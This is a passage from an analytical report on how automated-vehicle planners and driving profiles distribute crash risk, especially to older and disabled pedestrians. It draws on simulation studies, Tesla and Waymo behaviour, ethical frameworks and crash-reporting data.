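A developer could correct this without identifying anyone's age by applying an older person's injury curve to every pedestrian. The vehicle would then keep a little further from everyone, and its journeys would take slightly longer.

Forecasting errors are harder to correct. If the software confidently predicts that a slow walker will be 1.5 metres ahead of where she actually will be, it may calculate a near-zero probability of hitting her. Her risk then hardly affects the total, however heavily it is weighted, and the equality term uses the same wrong figure. Geisslinger notes that the planner does not account for poorer detection of underrepresented groups and leaves that problem to the perception software.

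Other researchers could test how much these omissions matter, for example by repeating the experiment with a separate injury curve for older pedestrians. The planner's code is public, and running all the test scenarios takes about 48 hours on a suitable computer, according to its online repository, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*.

### The test on 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger compared the "ethical" planner, which used the weights from the survey, with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the automated vehicle's own risk and a "standard" planner that had no risk term. Geisslinger also tested each of the three main principles alone. The figures below are the total estimated harm from all collisions in 2,000 scenarios, with each person's harm in a collision scored between 0 and 1.

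| Planner | Own vehicle | All other road users | Vulnerable road users (included in the previous column) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Lowest total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Least severe worst injury only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

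The selfish and ethical planners produced almost the same total harm, but vulnerable road users suffered 56% less harm with the ethical one. A threshold based on total harm would hardly distinguish the two. With the ethical planner, harm to the vehicle's own occupants rose by 0.51, and harm to people in other vehicles rose by about twice as much, from 3.16 to 4.23. These last two figures come from subtracting harm to vulnerable road users from harm to everyone outside the vehicle. The ethical planner therefore moved some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to other motorists and its own passengers.

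Nearly all the benefit to vulnerable road users came from including their risk in the planner's calculation. Minimising everyone's total risk cut their harm from 3.41 to 1.58, and adding the other principles reduced it only slightly further, to 1.50. Equality alone protected them best, but it raised harm to the vehicle's occupants by more than half compared with minimising total risk. Minimising only the worst possible injury produced poor results for everyone, probably because the planner avoided severe but very unlikely collisions while accepting more likely ones. The rule that picked path 2 in the invented example is different because it protects the person with the highest expected harm, which takes probability into account.

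When Geisslinger added a limit on acceptable risk to the ethical planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to as little as 12.00. The limit hardly changed how the harm was divided between groups. The strictest setting was slightly worse than the next strictest, possibly because the simulated traffic cannot react and may hit a car that slows or stops in front of it.

The differences between planners are uncertain because they depend on few severe collisions. Each collision adds at most 1 to a group's score, so as few as two could account for the gap of 1.91 between the selfish and ethical planners in harm to vulnerable road users. In the 2022 test with equal weights, Geisslinger and colleagues found that the ethical planner had lower calculated risks for vulnerable road users, but similar harm to third parties in the simulated crashes. Many scenarios were deliberately dangerous, so the results do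 not predict injury rates on real roads. The tests also left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the vehicle.

Geisslinger reports that the ethical and selfish planners produced paths that were hard to tell apart in individual scenarios, but their results differed over thousands of decisions. A regulator who watched a few test drives could easily miss such a transfer of risk.

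### Risk from the other person's side

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* criticises earlier planners for estimating risk only from the automated vehicle's perspective. A driver with the vehicle in their blind spot may be much less able to predict its movements than it is to predict theirs, and a collision can injure one side far more than the other. The 2026 planner therefore estimates both the risk each other road user poses to the automated vehicle and the risk the vehicle poses to them, taking into account their uncertainty about its next move. An egoistic version minimises the first risk, an altruistic version minimises the second, and a collective version minimises the average of the two.

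The researchers simulated 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions, 71 at merges and 65 on a highway. They ran each one seven times, once with the egoistic version and three times each with the collective and altruistic versions, at low, moderate and high uncertainty. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the vehicle's own risk cost by 7.45% to 8.71% and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.28%. The altruistic version had the worst overall result because it put its own vehicle at much more risk without consistently reducing the risk to others much further.

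In one left turn, the egoistic vehicle pulled out ahead of an approaching car, while the collective one waited. On average, the collective vehicle still covered only about 1% less distance in the T-junction scenarios. But it was not always more cautious. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed for a larger gap when they could not.

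This approach could help people who have trouble telling what a vehicle will do next, such as a blind pedestrian at a noisy junction. But the researchers gave everyone in a scene the same level of uncertainty, so the planner could not slow down specifically for the blind pedestrian. They set these levels by hand because models that estimate them are still at an early stage. The paper reports no separate results for pedestrians, and the simulated traffic did not react to the vehicle. The reductions of up to 22% are in the planner's own measure of risk, not in injuries.

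### Profiles on the road

Tesla lets drivers choose a named profile for Full Self-Driving, a system that still requires human supervision and so does not make the car an automated vehicle in the sense used here. In 2025 it added "Mad Max", which it said offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its "Hurry" profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Particle.news' *U.S. Auto Regulator Seeks Details on Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode* also lists a more cautious profile, "Sloth". Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that Tesla tried a Mad Max mode in 2018 and withdrew it after a public outcry.

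A driver who chooses a faster profile saves time, but much of the added danger falls on people outside the car who had no part in the choice. After drivers reported that cars in Tesla's new "Mad Max" mode exceeded speed limits, NHTSA asked the company for information. It added that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" (Claims Journal, 2025). The agency was already investigating 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). That investigation began before Tesla released the new mode, so the 58 reports are not evidence about its effects.

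These accounts describe no equivalent menu for Waymo's passengers, but the company has changed how its whole fleet drives. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes cars that began to roll forward when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the crossing, which is technically against the rules but common among human drivers. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a pedestrian called Schreiber says he was caught off guard when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed its front. EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* reports that passengers also noticed less hesitation and closer passes around obstacles.

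Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones disrupt traffic. This is reasonable, since other people may take risks to get round a car that keeps stopping. Passengers benefit too. The same article, extracted by Human Progress as *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes a 54-year-old who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they were not agile enough, and now has no problem doing so. But a car that moves off before a pedestrian is clear puts a slow walker at more risk than a faster one, because she spends longer in front of it. The article's individual accounts do not show whether injuries rose or fell.

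Waymo's overall record does not settle that question either. The Autopian's *Waymo Report Suggests Automated Vehicles Are Better at Avoiding Crashes Than Humans* describes a study of 56.7 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did. That figure compares Waymo with humans, not its earlier profile with its later one. If a more assertive profile reduced the advantage from 92% to 88%, Waymo would still look far safer than human drivers, but its pedestrian crash rate would have risen by half, from 8% of the human rate to 12%.

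Regulators have responded to particular failures rather than to the more assertive style as a whole. NHTSA investigated reports that Waymos had driven past stopped school buses, including 19 violations reported by schools in Austin (MotorBiscuit). In November 2026, California ordered the company off its freeways after problems in construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The school bus and hand signal cases concern when a vehicle yields and how long it waits, but neither involved comparing risks between groups of pedestrians. A CNN investigation also found close calls with pedestrians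 and cyclists (summarised in Maxwell, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, 2026).

Neither Tesla nor Waymo appears to have published how a change in driving profile affects older or disabled people. To measure this, a company would need to know which profile or software version each vehicle was using, and the age and mobility of the people it encountered. The company can find the profile or version in its own logs, but it would have to collect data on age and mobility separately.

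## What would a fair distribution of road risk be, and may a vehicle treat people differently?

In the invented example, profile A leads to 56 people being seriously injured per 100 million miles, compared with 58 for profile B and 100 for human drivers. But A's total includes nine older or disabled pedestrians and cyclists, compared with five for B and six for human drivers. Which profile is fairer depends on how risk should be shared, and there are at least six views on that.

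| Position | What it requires | Better profile |
|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | As few injuries as possible, whoever suffers them | A |
| Equal risk | Everyone's risk as close to equal as possible | B |
| Priority for the worst-off | The greatest protection for those in most danger | B |
| No group worse off | No group in more danger than from human drivers | B (A breaks the rule) |
| Correcting inequality | The largest improvements for groups that now suffer most | B, though it does too little |
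| Burdens on those who gain | More of the risk for people who use the vehicle | B, probably |

### Least total harm

Kalra and Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, make the best practical case for judging by the total. They compared releasing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, and hundreds of thousands more in some. Human drivers keep killing people during the wait, and automated vehicles may improve faster once they are on the road.

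This argument has force even for someone who prefers B. Suppose A is ready now, B needs another year, and the fleet would drive a billion miles in that year. If a regulator waits for B, human drivers will seriously injure 1,000 people in that time, compared with 560 under A. Waiting would spare 30 older or disabled people a serious injury, but 470 other people would suffer one that A would have prevented, and anyone who still favors waiting should be able to justify that to them.

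Once both profiles exist, the case for A is much weaker. Over a billion miles, B injures 40 fewer older and disabled people than A, but 60 more other people. RAND's argument is about delay, and choosing between two finished profiles causes none. Even before B is ready, a company could run A only on roads where few people cross on foot.

Defenders of the total can add that almost everyone hopes to grow old. Someone who gains from A as a young passenger and loses from it as an old pedestrian may still benefit overall across a lifetime. This is a serious argument about age, but it doesn't apply to people who are already old, and it barely applies to someone who has used a wheelchair since childhood.

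### Equal risk

To compare the risks of two groups, we need to know how often each encounters vehicles. Suppose that over the same 100 million miles, younger, non-disabled pedestrians and cyclists have seven million encounters, and older and disabled people have one million.

| Serious injuries per million encounters (invented) | Human drivers | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older or disabled | 6 | 9 | 5 |
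| Younger, non-disabled | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Ratio | 3 | 9 | 5 |

B is more equal than A on both measures. Compared with human driving, however, the difference under B is no smaller and the ratio is larger. Someone who cared only about the ratio would therefore have to prefer human driving, even though both groups are safer under B. That preference is open to what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, which holds that a theory of fairness should not favour a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

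In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey avoids the objection by putting the reduction of deaths and injuries first. Subject to that priority, Berkey argues, manufacturers should spread road risks equally among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, "unless there is a morally compelling reason" not to.

Berkey argues mainly against cars that always put their own occupants first. In one example, a human-driven bus carrying 31 people swerves into the path of an automated car on a cliff road. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the edge and killing everyone on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its single occupant has a 10% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is about 28 if the car keeps going and less than one if it hits the wall. Automated cars will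 probably be expensive at first, so cars that favoured their occupants in many such conflicts would shift risk from richer people to poorer ones.

One objection is that people who switch to a safer vehicle reduce the danger for everybody, and so deserve more of the benefit. Berkey would accept this if everyone could afford to switch. Another objection is that carmakers already sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants while endangering people in smaller cars, and few people think this is wrong. Berkey finds it troubling, and argues that relative safety on the road should not be for sale to whoever can pay.

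A harder objection to answer is that customers may refuse to buy a car that does not put them first, which would leave everyone with human drivers. Berkey concedes that unequal progress would be better than none, but expects customers to accept a fair car once they learn how much safer it is than an ordinary one. This is more a hope than a finding, and Berkey cites a survey by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which most people preferred to buy a car that protects its occupants. Berkey also doubts that many companies will voluntarily refrain from selling cars that put their occupants first, and would ideally have a law against it, because once one company sells them, its competitors probably have no duty to abstain.

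Wealth matters in this argument because many people cannot afford the safer option, and the woman with the walking frame similarly cannot choose to cross faster. Berkey expects that minimising total harm will usually equalise risk as well, because nobody can predict who will be where when a conflict arises. Berkey treats exceptions as unusual, such as someone who always travels a particular road in the same direction. This step fits the woman badly, because she crosses slowly every time she goes out. If a vehicle handles slow walkers badly, she and others like her will predictably bear the risk.

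### Burdens on those who gain

Pedestrians endanger nobody by using the road, and cyclists endanger others only a little. People who ride in vehicles create much more danger, for their own benefit, so Berkey finds it plausible that they should bear more of it. It might then be wrong for a vehicle to swerve into one pedestrian even if that were the only way to save several occupants. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017), the report of the German transport ministry's ethics commission, contains a similar principle: those who help to create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

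This favours B, which moves some harm from pedestrians to people in vehicles, who still suffer 34 fewer serious injuries than with human drivers. But it matters which people in vehicles are harmed. If the additional injuries fall on human drivers who run into the back of a braking taxi, they bear the harm from the taxi passengers' ride. Geisslinger's ethical planner likewise added more harm to people in other vehicles than to the occupants of its own.

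Berkey's view as a whole does not clearly favour A or B. The priority on reducing total harm favours A, which has two fewer injuries, while the argument about who creates the danger favours B. Berkey does not say how many additional injuries that argument could justify.

### Priority for the worst-off

Drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice, the philosopher Derek Leben has proposed that a vehicle in a crash should choose the action that gives the person with the worst chance of survival the best chance possible. He imagines people agreeing on a rule before they know whether they will be the passenger, the cyclist or the woman with the walking frame, and thinks they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position.

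Such a rule favours driving profile B, but it would also justify almost any added harm to others for a tiny gain to the worst-off. Suppose a profile C cut injuries to older and disabled people from 5 to 4.9 and raised injuries to occupants from 46 to 70. Strict priority for the worst-off would require C as long as each occupant's risk remained lower than each older pedestrian's.

A more moderate version gives extra weight to the worst-off without ignoring everyone else. Profiles A and B injure 47 and 53 people outside the older and disabled group, so with a weight of w on each injury inside the group:

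A's score = 47 + 9w, and B's score = 53 + 5w

B has the lower score whenever w is more than 1.5, so counting these injuries double favours B, but counting them 1.25 times does not.

### No group worse off, and correcting old inequalities

A rule that no group may face more danger than it did from human drivers is appealing because nobody has to accept more danger to make others safer. Koopman and Widen include such a rule among their criteria. In Recommendation 1 of *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), fourteen independent experts convened by the European Commission proposed that automated vehicles must not increase total physical harm, and that no category of road user "should end up being more at risk of harm" than with conventional driving.

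The recommendation applies separately to each new model and each update, so a company could not use its fleet's good average to excuse a more dangerous new driving profile. Cleaner air or lighter traffic could not compensate for more injuries either. In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), the European Transport Safety Council welcomed the work but wanted a stronger position on the baseline of safety.

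How well Recommendation 1 protects older and disabled people depends largely on how regulators divide road users into categories. The experts' examples are pedestrians, cyclists, motorbike users and vehicle passengers. If regulators looked only at how people travel, Profile A could satisfy the recommendation, because it reduces injuries to pedestrians and cyclists as a whole. In their introduction, the experts say they want automated driving to improve safety for the most vulnerable, "such as children, cyclists or elderly persons". This supports using narrower categories, although the recommendation does not require them.

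The rule also treats today's distribution of danger as an acceptable starting point. In the invented figures, human drivers injure older and disabled people three times as often per encounter as they injure other people, and a vehicle that kept that ratio forever would pass. Recommendation 5 would therefore go further by having researchers identify the groups that suffer the most harm for the time they spend on the road, and developers calibrate vehicles to reduce the largest disparities. Regulators could require vehicles to "behave differently around some categories of vulnerable road users". The experts argue that vulnerable people have had to adapt to vehicles until now, and that vehicles should adapt to them instead.

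B does not meet that standard. It makes older and disabled people safer, but the ratio of their risk to younger people's rises from three to five. Because B lowers younger people's risk to one injury per million encounters, it would have to lower older and disabled people's risk to three per million to keep the ratio at three.

The measure of exposure also affects the result. The experts suggest hours of road use, which would understate the danger to slow walkers. The woman takes 8.8 seconds to cross her street, and a younger adult takes 5.4. If both faced the same risk per crossing, her risk per hour would be 39% lower because she spends longer in the road.

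The German commission's report is best known for its positive risk balance, but its rule 5 also calls for defensive, anticipatory driving, "posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". In discussing unavoidable crashes, BMVI adds that software could justifiably minimise the number of victims if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be harmed. A fails this test because older and disabled people can know in advance that their risk will rise. B also fails if "in equal measure" is read literally, because it reduces younger pedestrians' risk by more than that of older and disabled people.

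### Does the ban on weighing lives forbid extra caution?

Rule 9 of the same German report seems to conflict with this. It prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in "unavoidable accident situations". German law and Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, likewise bar software from weighing lives by personal characteristics when harm is unavoidable. These rules raise the question of whether a vehicle may wait longer for a person who walks slowly, since doing so takes account of their physical constitution.

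A vehicle probably may treat people differently, because these bans apply when somebody will be harmed whatever the vehicle does. A vehicle that slows down 70 metres before a crossing is not choosing whom to hit, and it makes having to choose less likely. The German commission put rules 5 and 9 in the same code, so it presumably saw no contradiction between them. The European experts acknowledged the earlier ban on using age and gender in crash-avoidance software, but still recommended that vehicles behave differently around vulnerable people.

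The ban is meant to protect people from discrimination, but it would put disabled pedestrians in more danger if it covered rules about slow walkers. A vehicle would then have to time its approach for an average walker even when it measured that the person ahead was slower. This holds even if, as a critic could argue, a rule about slow walkers is in effect a rule about disabled people because a slow walk is often a sign of someone's physical constitution.

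The harder cases lie between ordinary driving and an unavoidable crash, because a planner may use the same formula to compare possible paths in both. Suppose a developer adds an injury curve for older people so that the vehicle leaves an 80-year-old more room. In an emergency, the same curve could make the vehicle hit a 30-year-old to spare the 80-year-old, the kind of choice the bans rule out. The developer could use one injury curve for everyone, or remove personal details from the calculation once every available path leads to a collision. The second option is harder to get right because the probability of a collision rises gradually, so somebody has to decide where the emergency begins.

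### Three ways to build in more caution

To protect older and disabled people better, a developer could program the vehicle to infer age or disability, to respond only to how people move, or to drive gently around everyone.

Inference gives the earliest warning, since a vehicle that recognises a walking frame at the kerb can slow down before the person using the frame takes a step. It will also make many mistakes. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pedestrians need extra time, and the software recognises 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It will flag 135 people, 95 of them wrongly, and miss 10 who need extra time. Some disabilities, such as deafness and dementia, often cannot be seen.

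Developers can allow for uncertainty by deciding which mistakes are worse. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, explain that image software normally outputs the most probable label, which amounts to treating every mistake as equally serious. It can instead choose the option with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = sum over possible mistakes of (probability × cost)

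If there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian needs more time, and failing to wait is 50 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5 for driving on and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for waiting. At that ratio, the vehicle should wait whenever the probability is above about 2%. But 5% of all pedestrians in this example need more time, so the vehicle would wait for nearly everyone, and inferring who needs more time would add little. Chan and colleagues also point out that software tuned to detect every person will mistake other things for people and brake too often.

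Inference requires cameras to sort passers-by by age or health. Even if the vehicle deletes each label immediately, the company may have to keep some recordings to check its error rates, the kind of surveillance that worries Moura. People may also find it demeaning if a taxi visibly treats them as frail, especially when they are not.

Responding to movement avoids most of these problems. The software has to measure each pedestrian's speed anyway, and can allow the same extra time whether someone is slow because of arthritis, a heavy suitcase or a toddler. If the vehicle 80 metres from the woman spends one second measuring her pace, it is then about 69 metres away, and she needs almost eight more seconds to reach the far kerb. To arrive one second after she does, it must average about 18 mph for the rest of the approach instead of 25. This delays its passengers by less than three seconds,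 plus the time needed to speed up again.

The method fails if there is no time to measure, for example when she steps out from behind a van 20 metres away. Movement also does not reveal that a brisk 75-year-old has fragile bones, or that a blind man standing at the kerb is about to cross.

Driving gently around everyone protects these people too, without singling anyone out or collecting more data. By Monfort and Mueller's formula, cutting impact speed from 25 mph to 20 lowers the risk of serious injury by 18 percentage points for a 75-year-old and 11 for a 30-year-old, although the younger person's risk falls by a larger proportion. The main drawback is delay. Driving at 20 mph instead of 25 adds about 22 seconds per kilometre, or nearly two minutes on a five-kilometre trip, for the passengers and anyone stuck behind them.

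Rear-end crashes depend largely on whether the driver behind can anticipate the braking. Braking for a false alarm is especially risky because that driver can see no reason to stop. A vehicle that waits too long for a measurement may have to brake hard. A steady lower speed surprises following drivers less often, but it may tempt impatient ones to overtake near a crossing. No study seems to have directly compared rear-end crashes under the three designs.

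Combining these approaches looks better than using any one alone. A moderate speed where people are likely to cross gives the vehicle time to measure each person's pace, and the software can wait longer when it detects a cane or walking frame. It does not need to estimate anyone's age or record who they are.

### What experts and the public prefer

Experts tend to favour caution but disagree about its limits. For *Policy considerations for the safe and equitable integration*, Martínez-Buelvas, Rakotonirainy and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people from government, universities and the transport industry, ten of them in Australia. One wanted a maximum speed of 20 or 30 km/h where there are pedestrians. Another expected that automated vehicles might keep a greater distance where the footpath is narrow or missing.

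Some participants worried, like Kalra and Groves, that strict rules would delay the safety benefits, while others feared a premature rollout. Participants from industry wanted to collect a great deal of data to improve detection, but others thought this could destroy public trust. The researchers invited 75 people, so the interviews show which arguments experts make but not how many experts accept each one.

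For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 academics and six people from industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. One expert said that vehicles should treat all road users equally, whatever their wealth or social identity. Another wanted vehicles to adjust their driving at junctions and merges to protect vulnerable people, but added that a vehicle that accepted no risk might never move. These views are compatible if equal treatment means equal concern for people's safety, which may require different manoeuvres around different people. A third expert warned that needless stops and excessive yielding disrupt traffic.

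The 18 experts also considered a video of an automated car behind a cyclist. The car's passenger is on the way to an important meeting, the opposite lane is empty, and double yellow lines forbid overtaking. Suryana and colleagues found that the experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about traffic rules. The description did not mention the cyclist's age or any disability, so the answers do not show whether the experts would have left more room for an older rider.

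For a study of public opinion, Martínez-Buelvas, Rakotonirainy and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions and support for policies enhancing safety and justice*, surveyed 384 Australian residents aged 18 to 82, of whom 30% reported a disability. Participants rated 15 policies from 1 to 7, including these:

| Policy | Average willingness to support it |
|---|---|
| Vehicles must first prove they can drive safely around vulnerable people | 5.7 |
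| Vehicles must let vulnerable people cross first at zebra crossings | 5.3 |
| The same between junctions, where pedestrians now have no priority | 4.7 |
| Vehicles must slow by 20 km/h where they share the road with vulnerable people | 4.5 |
| Fines for people who block a private automated vehicle | 3.7 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists must use apps or wearable devices that vehicles can detect | 3.3 |
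| Pedestrians and cyclists must wear reflective clothing or similar materials | 3.2 |

The least popular policies put the burden on people outside the vehicle. One 18-year-old wrote that a robot unable to see pedestrians "should not be allowed on the road". Martínez-Buelvas, Rakotonirainy and colleagues had already criticised an American proposal to equip pedestrians and cyclists with electronic beacons in *A transport justice approach to integrating vulnerable road users with automated vehicles* (2022). They argued on grounds of equality, fairness and access that relying on such devices makes the people in most danger responsible for their own protection, and depends on their being able to afford the technology.

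The survey presented no drawbacks for any policy, so it cannot show how much delay or how many passenger injuries people would accept to protect pedestrians. Answers may also depend on which role people imagine themselves in. Chan and colleagues collected 5,045 ratings from the public of how serious various perception errors would be, such as mistaking a person for the road. The ratings differed significantly between people who answered as passengers and people who answered as road users outside the car.

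In the Australian survey, respondents with a disability gave about 0.4 points more support to a group of policies that included proof of safety and accurate sensors. Older respondents gave less support to the policies on slowing down and giving priority. The estimate implies that a 75-year-old would rate them about 1.1 points lower than a 35-year-old with similar access to public transport. Age and access to public transport together explained only 9% of the variation in answers, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and university mailing lists, so the result may not hold for older Australians in general. Still, the result suggests developers should not assume older people want the caution others would design for them. Some may have answered as drivers, and others may not think of themselves as vulnerable.

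## What do the crash records of automated vehicles show about older and disabled people?

The most useful crash records come from Waymo, whose vehicles injure far fewer pedestrians and cyclists per mile than human drivers do. Nobody appears to have published how many of the injured were older or disabled. The totals are now low enough that a large rise in injuries to older pedestrians is unlikely, but we can infer almost nothing from them about smaller groups such as wheelchair users.

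### The largest comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety website, Waymo compares its number of crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The last column of the table, calculated for this report from those counts, gives the range of reductions that fit the data at 95% confidence if the human figure is treated as exact.

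| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| All injury crashes | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| All crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

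In the study of 56.7 million miles mentioned earlier, which ran to January 2025, the reduction was 92% for pedestrians and, according to Waymo's summary, 82% for cyclists. The reductions have therefore persisted while the mileage has grown almost fivefold. They show no sign that Waymo's more assertive driving since 2025 has injured more pedestrians overall, although a recent change would affect a cumulative average only slowly.

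Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and traffic counts from the same counties, excluding freeways. It then raises the human figure to account for unreported crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It also adjusts for location, which raises the figure further, because taxis spend more time in dense districts where human drivers crash more often. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) reported that the location adjustment had a 29% effect for injury crashes, using data to July 2024.

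The correction for unreported crashes and the adjustment for location are both reasonable, and the result does not depend on them. Without the correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes falls from 93 to about 63, and without either it falls to roughly 49. Seven crashes would still be 86% fewer than that.

Jang's problem, that an empty taxi has no passenger to injure, doesn't affect the pedestrian figure either, because the injured person is outside the car. Braking early for pedestrians could make front-to-rear crashes more common, but Waymo had 88 such crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers.

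Some weaknesses in the method affect the results for older pedestrians more than the overall results. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the traffic counts are annual averages. If its taxis do more of their driving in the evening than other cars do, and older people mostly walk in the daytime, the taxis will encounter fewer older pedestrians per mile. A low injury count for older pedestrians would then partly reflect when the taxis drive.

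The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If an impatient driver pulls around a stopped Waymo and hits a woman with a walking frame, the company may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but it does not count it in the comparison. Waymo excludes these crashes for consistency, since police records do not list untouched vehicles either. The figures therefore miss one way a driving profile can shift risk onto slow walkers.

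The results behind the average also vary widely by city. Injury crashes of all kinds were 90% below the figure for human drivers in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the vehicles drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

### Independent analyses and other companies

Outsiders can check much of this, because Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers. In October 2024 it began counting injuries of unknown severity, and in that release it thanked two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse. The insurance study described earlier used a different kind of record and supports Waymo's results, but Waymo took part in the study, and insurance claims do not separate pedestrians by age.

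Results for Waymo do not carry over to other fleets. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) found that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco crashed less often per mile than the human drivers used for comparison, while those of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, crashed considerably more often. The mileage was small, about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. The crash categories also put cyclists and scooter riders under "multiple vehicle collision", so even cyclists' crashes could not be tracked separately.

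Jang includes every company that files federal reports but compares only the mix of crash types, which cannot show whether anyone is safer. In Waymo's figures, pedestrian crashes fell from 9% of all injury crashes to 4%, but a rise in every other kind of crash could have caused the same drop in share.

### What the crash reports leave out

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report within five days any crash in which a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user, a term defined to include "persons traveling in wheelchairs". A collision with a wheelchair user should therefore reach the regulator, but searching the data for wheelchairs would not find it.

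NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* defines the fields used until June 2025. It classes anyone the vehicle hits as a pedestrian, a cyclist or "other", and records whether they were crossing, waiting to cross or moving along the road. Several facts an analyst would need are missing or hard to obtain.

| Information | What the federal reports contain |
|---|---|
| Age of the person struck | No field |
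| Disability, wheelchair, walking frame or cane | No field |
| How fast the person was moving | Only the type of movement, such as crossing |
| Each person's injury | Only the worst injury in the crash |
| Software version | A field, which the company may ask to keep confidential |
| Miles driven by the fleet | Only the odometer reading of the vehicle that crashed |

Each report also has a written narrative, which might mention a person's age or wheelchair. But the company does not have to include such details, and NHTSA removes personal and some commercial information before publication.

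Waymo's own list gives the date, place, type and severity of each crash, but not the victim's age or disability. This information would be easy to add. Waymo already requests police reports for its most serious crashes, and those reports normally give ages. They also have codes for disability, though these are less reliable. Only 16 of the injury crashes in Waymo's comparison are classed as pedestrian or cyclist crashes. Some may have no police report, but one person could probably look up the reports for the rest in a few weeks.

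In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep its reporting rules unchanged. It had received fourteen comments, several of which asked for more data. NHTSA replied that the reports serve as an early warning of defects and are "not currently a program designed to support normalized" comparisons, and that requiring companies to report fleet mileage would add to their burden.

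That objection is weaker for age and disability. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated vehicles. An extra field that took two minutes per report would add about 180 hours, less than 1% of the 19,208 hours that companies already spend on the whole scheme. A company may not know a victim's exact age when it files, but it could give an age range and correct it later.

### What single cases can show

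Without those fields, most of what the public knows about vulnerable victims comes from individual cases. The strongest evidence comes from cases that form a pattern, such as Waymos repeatedly driving past stopped school buses. These violations point to a fault in how the vehicles yield to children, even if nobody was hurt.

A single near miss is much harder to interpret. In *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, Maxwell (2026) reports that a two-year-old girl fell on a San Francisco crossing in August 2026. Her father, Ben Fisher, said a Waymo nearly ran her over and stopped within 13 feet of her. Waymo said the car would not have hit her.

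Both accounts could describe the same stop. At 25 mph, a car covers 13 feet in about a third of a second, so a slightly later reaction would have led to a collision, while at 10 mph it would have had almost a second to spare. Waymo's logs contain the car's speed and the moment it began to brake, which would show which account is closer to the truth. The case also matters for older people because they too fall on crossings, and a vehicle that predicts a pedestrian will keep moving is wrong about anyone who falls.

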